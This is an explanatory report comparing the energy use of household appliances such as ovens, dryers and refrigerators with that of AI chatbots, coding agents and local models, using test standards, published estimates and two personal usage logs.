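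A microwave that draws 1,000 W uses 0.08 kWh in five minutes. The US federal test for microwave ovens measures only standby power, so it does not define a standard use. The main source for yearly figures is the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which surveys households about their appliances and estimates how much electricity each kind uses. EIA's *Detailed household site electricity end-use consumption, part 2*, from the 2015 survey, estimates that the average microwave in metropolitan areas uses 123 kWh a year. That equals about 20 minutes a day at 1,000 W, although the clock and other standby electronics account for some of it.

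The European Union's test for electric hobs involves heating a pot of water to 90 °C and simmering it for 20 minutes. A 2014 EU regulation limits the energy used to 195 Wh per kilogram of water, or about 0.29 kWh for 1.5 litres. This limit is about twice the kettle's minimum per litre, mainly because of the simmering and the heat lost from the pot.

An oven has to heat its own walls and the air inside as well as the food. To test one for the EU energy label, a laboratory soaks a porous brick in water, chills it to 5 °C and measures the electricity needed to warm its centre by 55 °C. The label compares the result with a reference value that depends on the volume $V$ of the oven in litres:

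$$0.55 + 0.0042\,V\ \text{kWh}.$$

The reference value for a 70-litre oven is 0.84 kWh. On the scale introduced in 2014, a class A oven uses 82% to 107% of its reference value, or 0.69 to 0.90 kWh at this size. Cooking a large joint of meat for several hours uses more, and warming a pastry uses less.

According to the EIA, electric stoves, ovens and cooktops together use an average of 238 kWh a year in metropolitan households and 277 kWh in rural ones. The metropolitan average is 0.65 kWh a day, less than one cycle of the EU oven test uses. Ovens draw a lot of power, but most households do not run them every day.

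### How the official dryer test works

A clothes dryer uses more electricity per use than any of these kitchen appliances. The US Department of Energy (DOE) defines one use in its test method, *Appendix D2 to Subpart B of Part 430*. The laboratory wets 8.45 pounds (3.8 kg) of dry test cloth until the water weighs 57.5% as much as the cloth, and the dryer must then bring the moisture down to 2% or less.

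A dryer with a moisture or temperature sensor runs its normal program to the end, including the cooling phase. For a dryer with only a timer, the laboratory stops the machine once the cloth is nearly dry and multiplies the energy by 1.18 to reflect how people use such dryers at home. The test also adds a share of the year's standby electricity to each load. The result is the weight of cloth dried per kWh.

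ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency label, lists a certified vented dryer from GE at 3.93 pounds of laundry per kWh, or 2.15 kWh per load. The test cycle took 71 minutes, so the average power was about 1,800 W.

Most of this energy goes into evaporating water. The test load loses about 2.1 kg of water, and evaporating a kilogram takes about 0.67 kWh, which gives

$$2.1\ \text{kg} \times 0.67\ \text{kWh/kg} \approx 1.4\ \text{kWh}.$$

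A vented dryer loses heat by blowing warm, damp air out of the house. A heat-pump dryer cools the air until the water condenses and uses the heat this releases to warm the air again, so it can use less than 1.4 kWh per load. ENERGY STAR (2024) estimates that heat-pump dryers use around 70% less energy than conventional dryers.

DOE's analysis of small dryers gives similar results. In its rule published in the Federal Register (2024), a basic ventless compact dryer dries 2.03 pounds per kWh and a heat-pump version dries 6.80. For the 3-pound load that the test prescribes for compact machines, the basic dryer uses 1.48 kWh and the heat-pump version uses 0.44 kWh, a saving of 70%. For compact dryers that run on an ordinary 120-volt American socket, the saving is 63%.

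The figures depend heavily on the test used. The same rule shows a legal minimum of 3.61 pounds per kWh for 120-volt compact dryers under an older test, but a basic model reaches only 2.36 under the newer one. In Canada, the average yearly energy use of new dryers was 34.9% lower in 2019 than in 2000, but Natural Resources Canada's *Energy Consumption of Clothes Dryers* attributes the decrease to a change in the test procedure. Comparing an old figure with a new one therefore requires checking which test each comes from.

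Even the newer federal test simplifies real laundry. According to the Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance (NEEA, 2022), it uses a single mode and a uniform load of thin, fairly small cloths, half cotton and half synthetic. Jeans and towels hold more water and dry less evenly. The alliance therefore developed its own procedure, which adds three laboratory tests with other settings and loads and combines all four results in a weighted average. It has checked this average against dryers in people's homes.

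A DOE leaflet advises people to fill the dryer, because drying a few items takes nearly as much energy as drying a full load. This is most likely true of a dryer on a timer. A dryer with a working sensor should use less energy on a small load because there is less water to evaporate, although it still has to heat its drum.

Dryers also affect heating and cooling bills. A vented dryer indoors pushes warm room air outside, while a ventless one leaves its heat in the house. DOE's analysis for the Federal Register relied on a European study in which this effect added an average of 3% to the energy use of vented dryers and subtracted an average of 11% from that of ventless ones.

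### Yearly figures for dryers and refrigerators

A typical American electric dryer uses about 770 kWh a year, based on a chart in ENERGY STAR's *Clothes Dryers* that lists 769 kWh for a standard dryer. The chart credits the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs ENERGY STAR with the Department of Energy (DOE). The DOE test assumes 283 loads a year, which works out to about 2.7 kWh per load.

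Other official sources use different numbers of loads. According to ENERGY STAR, the average American family washes about 300 loads a year. For its 2024 rule, DOE calculated an average of 213 dryer loads a year from EIA's 2020 survey of 18,496 homes. From March 2028, the official test will be based on 236. The GE dryer that uses 608 kWh a year at 283 loads would use about 458 kWh at 213.

EIA's *Detailed household site electricity end-use consumption, part 1* (2023) estimates that homes with an electric dryer used an average of 680 kWh for drying in 2020. At 213 loads, that is 3.2 kWh per load, more than the 2.7 kWh implied by the ENERGY STAR chart. The energy and load averages cover slightly different groups of homes, so the calculation is rough, but older dryers and heavier laundry would be expected to give a higher figure.

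Energy use rises with household size. The EIA estimates 391 kWh a year for people who live alone, 943 kWh for households of four and 1,231 kWh for households of six or more. Homes in large apartment buildings average 497 kWh, compared with 725 kWh for detached houses.

These figures will fall as people replace their dryers. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a group that campaigns for efficiency rules, expects the standards DOE adopted in 2024 to save about 40% compared with the least efficient dryers now on sale. Heat-pump dryers already save more. A 70% saving would cut annual use from 769 kWh to about 230 kWh.

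A refrigerator runs all year, so it makes more sense to measure its energy per day than per use. In the 2015 survey, the main refrigerator in metropolitan homes used 586 kWh a year on average, which is 1.6 kWh a day or a mean power of 67 W. The ENERGY STAR chart gives a similar figure of 596 kWh a year. Some homes have a second refrigerator, so the average per home for all refrigerators was higher, at 756 kWh a year.

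| Appliance | One use | Energy per use (kWh) | Energy per year (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | One litre brought to the boil | At least 0.10 | At least 36, at one litre a day |
| Microwave | Five minutes at 1,000 W | 0.08 | 123 |
| Electric hob | EU test with 1.5 litres of water | Up to 0.29 | 238, together with the oven |
| Electric oven | EU test of a 70-litre, class A oven | 0.69–0.90 | 238, together with the hob |
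| Vented dryer | US test load of 3.8 kg | 2.2–2.7 | 608–769, at 283 loads |
| Heat-pump dryer | US test load of 3.8 kg | About 0.8 | About 230, at 283 loads |
| Refrigerator | One day | 1.6 | 586 |

According to the EIA, refrigerators account for 7% of the electricity used in American homes, dryers for 5%, and microwaves and electric cooking for about 1% each. These shares are averages over all homes, including those that cook or dry clothes with gas.

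Appliance figures, like AI figures, depend on what is counted. The ENERGY STAR chart gives 590 kWh a year for a clothes washer, while EIA's 2020 estimate is 69 kWh. EIA counts the electricity that runs the machine and puts the energy for hot water under water heating. The ENERGY STAR figure probably includes that energy.

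## Estimates and usage logs for AI run in data centres

Published estimates of the energy used for a single chatbot answer differ more than tenfold, mostly because researchers made different assumptions about how long the answer is and how many users share a chip. Nobody has defined a standard answer for these estimates, in the way that dryer tests specify the weight of the laundry.

### The 3 Wh estimate

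One ChatGPT query is often said to use 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. The figure comes from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries. In 2025, Epoch AI traced it to an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis assumed that the model, GPT-3.5, had 175 billion parameters, ran on Nvidia's A100 chips, and read 4,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 for each query. De Vries converted the computing into energy using the server's maximum power, 800 W per chip.

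The main problem is the length of the answer. A text of 2,000 tokens has about 1,500 words, whereas the average answer in a large collection of real chatbot conversations had fewer than 270 tokens. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, a newer model (GPT-4o) and a newer chip (the H100). A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters. One answer then takes

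$$500 \times 2 \times 100\ \text{billion} = 10^{14}\ \text{operations}.$$

An H100 can perform almost $10^{15}$ operations per second, but Epoch AI assumed that it manages only 10% of that when answering queries, because it often has to wait for data from memory. The answer therefore takes about one second of chip time. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 accounts for up to 1,500 W, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 70% of that:

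$$1{,}500\ \text{W} \times 0.7 \times 1\ \text{s} = 1{,}050\ \text{J} \approx 0.3\ \text{Wh}.$$

Epoch AI chose values that tend to make the result too high, but found that other assumptions could give about 0.1 to 4 Wh. The calculation gives good reason to think that 3 Wh was too high for a typical answer, but it does not establish the true figure.

### Figures from Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI

Google measured its own servers and estimated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 0.14 Wh of this to the AI chips, 0.06 Wh to the main processors and memory, 0.02 Wh to idle machines held in reserve, and 0.02 Wh to cooling and other overheads. The total is 1.7 times the energy of the AI chips alone. It includes the energy used by smaller models that classify prompts and choose which model answers them.

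To calculate its median energy per prompt, Google works out the average for each of its models, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and reports the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues prefer this to an overall average because a small share of prompts, such as those with very many tokens, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is therefore a fair description of an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate Google's total energy use.

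The figure also goes out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, with better models accounting for a factor of 23 and better use of the machines for a factor of 1.4. This implies that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, well above de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT, so the older figure of 3 Wh was plausible for some chatbots of the time.

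OpenAI has disclosed much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but noted that much information was missing. Altman did not say which models the figure covers, how long the answers were or what the system boundary was. Even with those details, the figure would not be directly comparable with Google's, because OpenAI's is an average and Google's is a median. If a few long queries pull up OpenAI's average, its median could be lower than Google's.

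A July 2026 Epoch AI explainer by Ostrovsky gives a higher estimate of about 0.6 Wh for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. It does not show the calculation or say how large that share is. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that training, chip manufacture and other upstream processes probably used no more energy than running ChatGPT. If so, including that energy would at most double the earlier estimate of 0.3 Wh, which is consistent with the new figure, although newer models or longer answers could also explain part of the increase.

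### The Microsoft study

Eight Microsoft researchers tried to calculate the energy of a query from published data on servers and open models. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, use the formula

$$E = \frac{\text{PUE}}{3.6} \times \frac{P \times L}{\text{TPS}}$$

where $E$ is the energy of a query in watt-hours, $P$ the server's power in kilowatts, $L$ the number of tokens in the answer, and TPS the number of tokens per second that the server writes for all its users together. Dividing $L$ by TPS gives the query's share of the server's time. Multiplying by the power gives kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts these to watt-hours. The data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds cooling and other overheads.

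Oviedo and colleagues took the speed from published tests of fully loaded servers. The standard server has eight H100 chips and a maximum power of 10.2 kW, and they assumed it typically runs at 70% of that. They set the PUE mostly between 1.05 and 1.40 and the median answer length at 300 tokens, with half of all answers between 129 and 618 tokens. Since none of these quantities has a single correct value, they drew 10,000 random combinations of values and calculated the energy for each.

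As a rough example, a server that draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens per second uses 3.1 J per token. A 300-token answer takes about 930 J, or 0.26 Wh. Adding 20% for overhead brings this to 0.31 Wh.

That is also the median that Oviedo and colleagues found for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Smaller models used less, with medians of 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, which has a mixture-of-experts design.

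| Source | Energy per answer (Wh) | How obtained | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | About 3 | Calculation for GPT-3.5 | Servers at full power |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | Calculation for GPT-4o | Servers and overhead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.34 (average) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Elsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 0.24 (median) | Measurement of Gemini | Servers, idle reserve and overhead |
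| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | 0.31 (median) | Simulation of large open models | Busy servers and overhead |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | 0.6 | Calculation not shown | Also a share of development |

In the version of their paper published in *Joule* in 2026, Oviedo and colleagues conclude that prominent earlier estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Both ends of that range come from the International Energy Agency's figures, adjusted to the same numerical precision. Its 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 is about four times the simulated 0.63 Wh, and its 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B is about twenty times the simulated 0.06 Wh. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B from the AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that measures models on H100 chips, comes out about eleven times too high.

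Batching is the main explanation. The AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, while a commercial service runs many at once. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two benchmarks' results for the same Llama model differ sixfold, partly because of batching. In tests on an H100, Verma found even larger savings from batching, so an error of this size is plausible.

The Microsoft study was written entirely by employees of the company, which operates AI data centres and has an interest in low figures. It did not use data from Microsoft's own servers, so outsiders can check the inputs, but the result is a simulation of what a well-run service would use. Independent measurements give it some support. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ML.ENERGY benchmark from Chung and colleagues measured 0.21 Wh per answer for the chips alone. Multiplying by Google's factor of 1.7 for the rest of the system gives 0.36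 Wh, close to the simulated 0.39 Wh.

A more serious limitation is that Oviedo and colleagues assume busy servers and leave out idle machines in their 0.31 Wh median. They add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking only when they calculate totals. Their total for a billion ordinary queries is 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per query, more than twice the median. Most of the difference comes from long answers, which raise the average but hardly affect the median.

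### Long answers

When Oviedo and colleagues assumed a median answer of 5,000 tokens, as is common in reasoning mode, the median energy per query rose to 3.91 Wh, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. If one query in ten were this long, a billion queries would use 1.7 GWh, or an average of 1.7 Wh each.

The 3.91 Wh estimate is probably too low for the servers that Oviedo and colleagues modelled. The speed tests covered answers of up to 4,000 tokens, and they assumed that speed stays constant beyond that, but real servers slow down as the stored history grows. Newer chips use less energy, though. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B200, for answers that averaged more than 11,000 tokens.

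Oviedo and colleagues expect the energy used per query to fall further. In their simulation of ordinary queries, the median would drop from 0.31 Wh to 0.16 Wh with better hardware and cooling alone, to 0.11 Wh with better server software alone, and to 0.08 Wh with better models alone. Together, the three could cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. These estimates are based on published tests of separate techniques, and some of the savings depend on smaller models giving equally good answers.

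Long inputs also increase energy use. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would use 2.5 Wh to process 10,000 tokens and answer a question about them, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. Further questions about the same document need not require processing it again. Epoch AI also thought that better methods could greatly reduce the energy used for very long inputs.

### Images and video

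The figures so far are for text. Oviedo and colleagues exclude image and video generation because it works differently and uses more energy. glia.ca's *ccai 2026* (2026) gives about 680 kWh for an hour of AI-generated video. At that rate, a five-second clip uses 0.94 kWh, nearly 4,000 times as much as Google's median text prompt.

This figure is weak evidence for how much energy a commercial video service uses. It is second-hand and appears to come from reporting by *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. The energy also depends on the model, the resolution and the length of the clip, so scaling up from a short clip to an hour of video may be misleading. But even if the figure were twenty times too high, a five-second clip would still use about 47 Wh, far more than a short text answer.

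### How coding agents use tokens

Couch (2026) explains in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* how one request to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turns into many model calls. Before the user types anything, the program has nearly 20,000 tokens to send to the model, about 3,100 of instructions and 16,400 describing the available tools. If the user asks the agent to get to know a project, the model replies with a command, for example to list the files. The user's computer runs the command and sends back the result along with the whole conversation so far. The model reads this and replies with another command. A single message can lead to five or ten such calls.

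Providers store the intermediate results from the reading phase in a cache and reuse them at the next call, because processing the whole conversation from scratch each time would waste a lot of energy. They count each reused token as a "cache read" and charge much less for it than for a new one.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens an AI agent uses when working on software problems. They ran an agent called OpenHands on 500 real problems with eight different models, four times per problem. On average, a problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation of several exchanges about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code. Most of the agent's tokens were input tokens. In an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest category at every stage of the work.

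For the same model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Accuracy was highest in runs of intermediate cost, and in expensive runs the model often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

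The models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on those that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi-K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task is now a more useful measure than energy per query. These results support that, because an agent that uses little energy per call can still use a lot per solved problem.

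Bai and colleagues measured tokens rather than energy. Using 1,200 times as many tokens does not mean using 1,200 times as much energy, because a cached token takes much less energy than a written one. Boettiger cites a 2025 study that measured energy and found that two agent methods used 62 to 137 times as much per task as a single exchange. That study tested different agents on different tasks, so its ratios are not directly comparable with the token ratio.

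### From tokens to watt-hours

Claude Code records the tokens in every model call, but Anthropic does not publish their energy use, so users who want to estimate it need a per-token figure from elsewhere. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by John Bistline and colleagues from the climate-software company Watershed, proposes 0.32 Wh per 1,000 tokens read and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 tokens written for models run by large cloud companies.

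These factors come from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for its median prompt. Google does not give the number of tokens in that prompt, so Bistline and colleagues assumed about 500, along with a ratio of three to one between the writing and reading phases. The factors fit a prompt with 375 tokens read and 125 written, with each group using 0.12 Wh. If the real prompt had 1,000 tokens in the same proportions, both factors would be half as large. Bistline and colleagues then multiply by a PUE of 1.10, although Google's figure already includes cooling and other overheads, so they count an overhead of about 10% twice.

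*An open framework for AI emissions measurement* applies its method to an imaginary company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, which reads 13.2 billion tokens and writes 4.4 billion. With the factors above, this takes about 9,300 kWh. Emissions, including those from training and hardware, are 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Multiplying the company's spending by the data-processing industry's average emissions per dollar gives 13.4 tonnes. According to Bistline, using a common benchmark that tests one request at a time gives 54 tonnes.

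Training accounts for 32% to 56% of the company's footprint, depending on how many tokens the model processes over its lifetime. The paper uses a figure of 10,000 tonnes for training a leading model, based on a disclosure by Meta, and divides it by 100 trillion tokens. No developer of a leading model publishes the actual number.

### Two usage logs

Couch, who works in software, estimated the energy of about a month of Claude Code use in January 2026. Couch calculated the energy per token from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens, and assumed, based on Anthropic's prices, that an output token takes five times as much energy as a new input token and a cached token takes a tenth as much. This gives 390 Wh per million new input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens.

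Couch's median session had 24 model calls and about 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 Wh. A median day, with two or three agents running side by side for several hours, came to about 1,300 Wh. Couch calls this "napkin math" and deliberately used Epoch AI's longest and least efficient case. With the factors for a 10,000-token input, the same day would come to about 660 Wh. Couch also applied GPT-4o's estimated energy per token to Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did most of the work.

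Energy use per dollar spent provides a rough check on the estimates. Couch's usage is about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's list prices. The imaginary company in the Watershed paper uses about 93 Wh per dollar, based on Google's measurements instead of Epoch AI's calculation. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the company has a different mix of tokens.

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, describes much heavier use. Its author, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works for the payments company Stripe, analysed eight weeks of his Claude Code logs. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. The central estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh for the whole period.

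Energy use averaged 3.0 kWh a day and reached 11 kWh on the heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large analysis of geographical data. The median session used about 600 Wh, almost fifteen times as much as Couch's. Most of this gap comes from the amount of work rather than the method of calculation. Hausfather's median session had around 10 million tokens, so it used about 60 Wh per million tokens, compared with 69 Wh for Couch's.

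The token counts themselves are reliable if the user reads the logs correctly. Claude Code writes several lines for one model response and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up every line would have more than doubled Hausfather's total. Both authors counted each response once.

### Why re-reading dominates the uncertainty

About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4% were text that the model wrote, because an agent rereads the record of its earlier steps at each new step. In a 100-step task, it rereads a file from the first step 99 times. Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens were spread over 14,000 calls, an average of about 230,000 tokens per call, or roughly the length of two novels. In an average call, the model wrote about 900 tokens and read some new material, and nearly all the rest was the record of earlier steps.

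Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a new input token, because it has 10% of the price, and also tried 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. Applying Watershed's factors to the log gives approximately the following totals.

| Energy of a cached token, relative to a new one | Re-reading (kWh) | New input and writing (kWh) | Total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 54 | 65 |
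| 10% | 108 | 54 | 162 |
| 25% | 270 | 54 | 324 |

The whole range comes from one assumption about re-reading, since the energy for new input and writing stays the same. Prices are only indirect evidence for that assumption because they also reflect business strategy. Reusing a cached token saves the arithmetic of the reading phase, but the provider has to store the results, and the chip has to use them again for each token it writes. Batching does not reduce this repeated use, which is the $KL$ term in the formula by Niu and colleagues. The true energy of a cached token therefore depends on how much the model writes at each step, how the provider stores the cache, and how many tokens the cache holds.

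Hausfather also applied Couch's factors and those of claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from prices. All the results fell between about 70 and 330 kWh. This agreement is limited confirmation, because both of those methods also assume that a cached token takes about 10% of the energy of a new one.

The range leaves out some other uncertainties. Couch mentions an analysis that found a written token takes about 15 times as much computing as an input token when the input is a few thousand tokens long. If energy followed the same ratio in Google's median prompt, reading would account for less of the 0.24 Wh, and Hausfather's central estimate would fall to about 70 kWh. The estimate could also be too low. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* warns that constant factors per token tend to underestimate the energy used for work with long inputs, because reading and writing both take more energy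 per token as the history grows.

The exact total is therefore uncertain, but this kind of use almost certainly takes far more energy than chatting. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, 1,138 prompts would have used less than 0.3 kWh, and even the lowest estimate is more than 200 times that.

### How typical the two users are

Couch and Hausfather are not typical users. Both use agents heavily for technical work, and both examined their own logs because they suspected the usual chatbot figures did not apply to them. Hausfather writes that software engineers, researchers and data analysts probably use far more than most people. Multiplying 150 Wh by the number of prompts everyone sends would therefore greatly overestimate total energy use.

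The figure per prompt does not apply well even to other users of coding agents, because it depends on how much work a person assigns at once, how long the agent runs and which model it uses. Hausfather estimates from prices that a smaller model uses perhaps a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about energy, calculated that a hypothetical heavy user making 24 agent requests a day would use 2.4 kWh, or 100 Wh per request. Couch's median session, with five typed messages, comes to about 8 Wh per message.

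Agents may make such use more common. Hausfather describes them as the fastest-growing way software engineers and scientists use AI. For now, over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky. The range of 0.24 to 0.6 Wh is a much better guide than either log to the energy one of those chatbots uses for a short answer.

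## How AI and appliances are put on a common scale

A fair comparison between AI and an appliance needs an energy figure for each and the amount of use each figure covers. Comparing one device's power at a given moment with another's energy over a day is an error. While generating text, a graphics card running qwen2.5:7b locally draws 119 W, almost twice the 67 W that a refrigerator averages. But fifty prompts a day keep the card busy for less than six minutes and use about 11 Wh, while the refrigerator uses about 1,600 Wh a day.

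This error can also make AI look better than it is. In The Climate Brink, Hausfather estimates 3.0 kWh for an average day of coding-agent use, which is a mean power of 125 W over 24 hours, far below a dryer's 1,800 W. But the dryer finishes its load in 71 minutes and uses 2.1 kWh, less than the agents use in a day.

### The common table

All the figures below are in watt-hours, so those for an hour of use equal the average power in watts.

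| Activity | Energy (Wh) | What the figure counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local answer, reasoning off | 0.03–0.24 | Graphics card only | Measured |
| One local answer, reasoning on | 0.17–1.0 | Graphics card only | Measured |
| An hour of continuous local generation | 63–130 | Graphics card only | Measured |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Servers, idle reserve and cooling | Measured by Google |
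| Long reasoning answer from a large model | 3.9 (middle half 2.2–7.1) | Busy servers and cooling | Simulated |
| A day of heavy coding-agent use | 1,300 (Couch), 3,000 (Hausfather) | Data centre, without the user's computer | Tokens logged, energy estimated |
| An hour on an Xbox Series X, average in homes | 122 | Console, without the television | Modelled from metered consoles |
| An hour on a PlayStation 5, new games | 215 | Console, without the television | Measured |
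| An hour on a gaming computer, mid-range card | 300–350 | Whole computer, without the monitor | Measured |
| An hour on a gaming computer, RTX 5090 | 775 | Whole computer, without the monitor | Measured |
| One oven use (EU test, 70 litres, class A) | 690–900 | Whole appliance | Range set by the label |
| One load in a vented dryer (US test) | 2,200–2,700 | Whole appliance, with a share of standby | Test result and yearly average |

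None of these figures includes the energy used to train AI models or manufacture equipment. The largest AI figure, for a day of running agents, is about 100,000 times the smallest, for a short answer on a home computer, while the figures for games and appliances differ by a factor of about 20. Whether AI uses more energy than a dryer therefore depends mostly on how the AI is used.

### An hour of generating text and an hour of gaming

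The fairest comparison between a local model and a game uses the same type of graphics card and counts only the card's electricity use. The RTX 4060 Ti draws an average of 152 W in games at 4K. Zähl and colleagues measured 119 W when it ran qwen2.5:7b, so an hour of continuous text generation uses 119 Wh, or 78% as much as an hour of gaming.

Few people keep a local chatbot generating text for a full hour. At 57.5 tokens per second, the model would produce 207,000 tokens in that time, almost two novels. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 14,400 words in an hour, which the card can generate in under six minutes using 11 Wh. Idling at 20 W for the rest of the hour adds 18 Wh. The total of 29 Wh is about a fifth of what the game uses. An unattended agent that keeps the card busy for the full hour uses 119 Wh.

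The gap between the full hour of generation and the game would probably be wider if measured at the wall socket, because a game also keeps the main processor busy.

### A console hour and 900 prompts

One hour of a new game on a PlayStation 5 uses as much energy as

$$\frac{215\ \text{Wh}}{0.24\ \text{Wh}} \approx 900$$

median Gemini prompts. A person would have to send one every four seconds to match the console. At a more realistic 20 prompts an hour, the data centre uses 4.8 Wh, about a 45th of the console's energy.

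The number of prompts equivalent to using an appliance depends heavily on the energy assumed for each prompt. Cal Poly Humboldt's *AI Energy Use Fact Sheet* equates an hour on a PlayStation 5 with 209 chats because it assumes a round 1 Wh per chat. The next table shows the results for other per-prompt figures, all based on 215 Wh for an hour of console use.

| One prompt | Energy (Wh) | Prompts per console hour |
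|---|---|---|
| Gemini, chips only, at the most efficient sites | 0.10 | 2,150 |
| Gemini, servers and cooling | 0.24 | 900 |
| Large open model, simulated | 0.31 | 690 |
| Free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 | 360 |
| Long reasoning answer | 3.9 | 55 |
| Hausfather's average coding-agent prompt | 150 | 1.4 |

The console uses far more energy than 20 ordinary chat prompts on any of these figures. A few dozen long reasoning answers use roughly as much as the console, and two of Hausfather's agent prompts use more.

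### A year of drying and a year of agents

A typical American electric dryer uses about 770 kWh a year. At the 0.31 Wh per answer that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for large models, this equals

$$\frac{770{,}000\ \text{Wh}}{0.31\ \text{Wh}} \approx 2.5\ \text{million}$$

answers, or one every 13 seconds, day and night.

Heavy use of AI agents can consume more electricity than a clothes dryer. Hausfather extrapolates the eight-week log to a full year and gets 1.1 MWh (1,100 kWh), with a range of 0.4 to 2.2 MWh. The central estimate is 1.4 times the dryer's consumption, and the range runs from about half of it to nearly three times as much. The Climate Brink describes the emissions from a year of agent use as "a bit more" than a dryer's. Both emissions figures use the same grid average, so the central estimate is again about 40% higher.

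A dryer also serves a whole household, while the log covers one person. According to the EIA, Americans who live alone and have an electric dryer use an average of 391 kWh a year for drying. Hausfather's central estimate is 2.8 times that.

### Prompts, hours, tasks and years

Energy per prompt is a better measure for chat than for agents, which make many model calls for one request. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips instead of the distance.

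An hour is a natural unit for gaming because players want time spent playing. With AI agents, the time a person spends can differ from the time the machine runs. Someone can start several agents in a minute and leave them working in parallel, so the energy used per hour of the person's attention may be very high even if each agent uses little energy.

The energy per finished task includes failed attempts. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* gave the example of a hypothetical person who needs ten attempts to get a good image for a flyer. Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* quotes the magazine's estimate of 1.2 Wh for one high-quality image, so the ten attempts use 12 Wh. A dryer normally needs one run per load, so its energy per use and per finished task are almost the same.

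Yearly totals account for how often people use each technology. PlayStation's *Our products* estimates that the first PlayStation 5 uses about 134 kWh a year with more than three hours of active use a day. A person who sends fifty median Gemini prompts a day and runs no agents would use 4.4 kWh a year, about a thirtieth as much. Hausfather's agents would use eight times as much as the console.

### Chips, whole machines and screens

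Measuring one computer's energy use at the graphics card and another's at the wall socket makes the first seem to use less energy than it does. Google's full figure for a Gemini prompt is 2.4 times its narrower one. A difference that large could reverse a close comparison, but not one with a 45-fold gap.

The user's own screen can matter more, and neither Google's figure nor Sony's includes it. Hausfather estimates that a laptop draws about 50 W, and Elsworth and colleagues use 100 W for a modern television. Adding these devices raises an hour with 20 prompts from 4.8 Wh to 55 Wh and an hour on the PlayStation from 215 Wh to 315 Wh. The hour of gaming then uses about six times as much energy as the hour of chat, instead of 45 times.

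The laptop uses most of the energy in that hour of chatting. But with heavy agent use, Hausfather estimates that the data centre uses 3.0 kWh, while a 50 W laptop running for eight hours uses 0.4 kWh.

### Training and manufacture

For a fair comparison, if the figure for AI includes training, the figure for a console should include developing the games and building the console, as well as electricity. Sony estimates that playing downloaded games on the last version of the PlayStation 4 has a carbon footprint of 50 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per hour, including manufacture, transport, disposal, game development and the network. The figure for a typical gaming computer is about 90 g.

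That version of the PlayStation 4 drew 78 W in Sony's three test games. At a carbon intensity of 345 g per kWh, the console's electricity would cause 27 g of emissions an hour, so roughly half of the 50 g would come from everything else. Sony's page does not give the carbon intensity it used, so this split is approximate.

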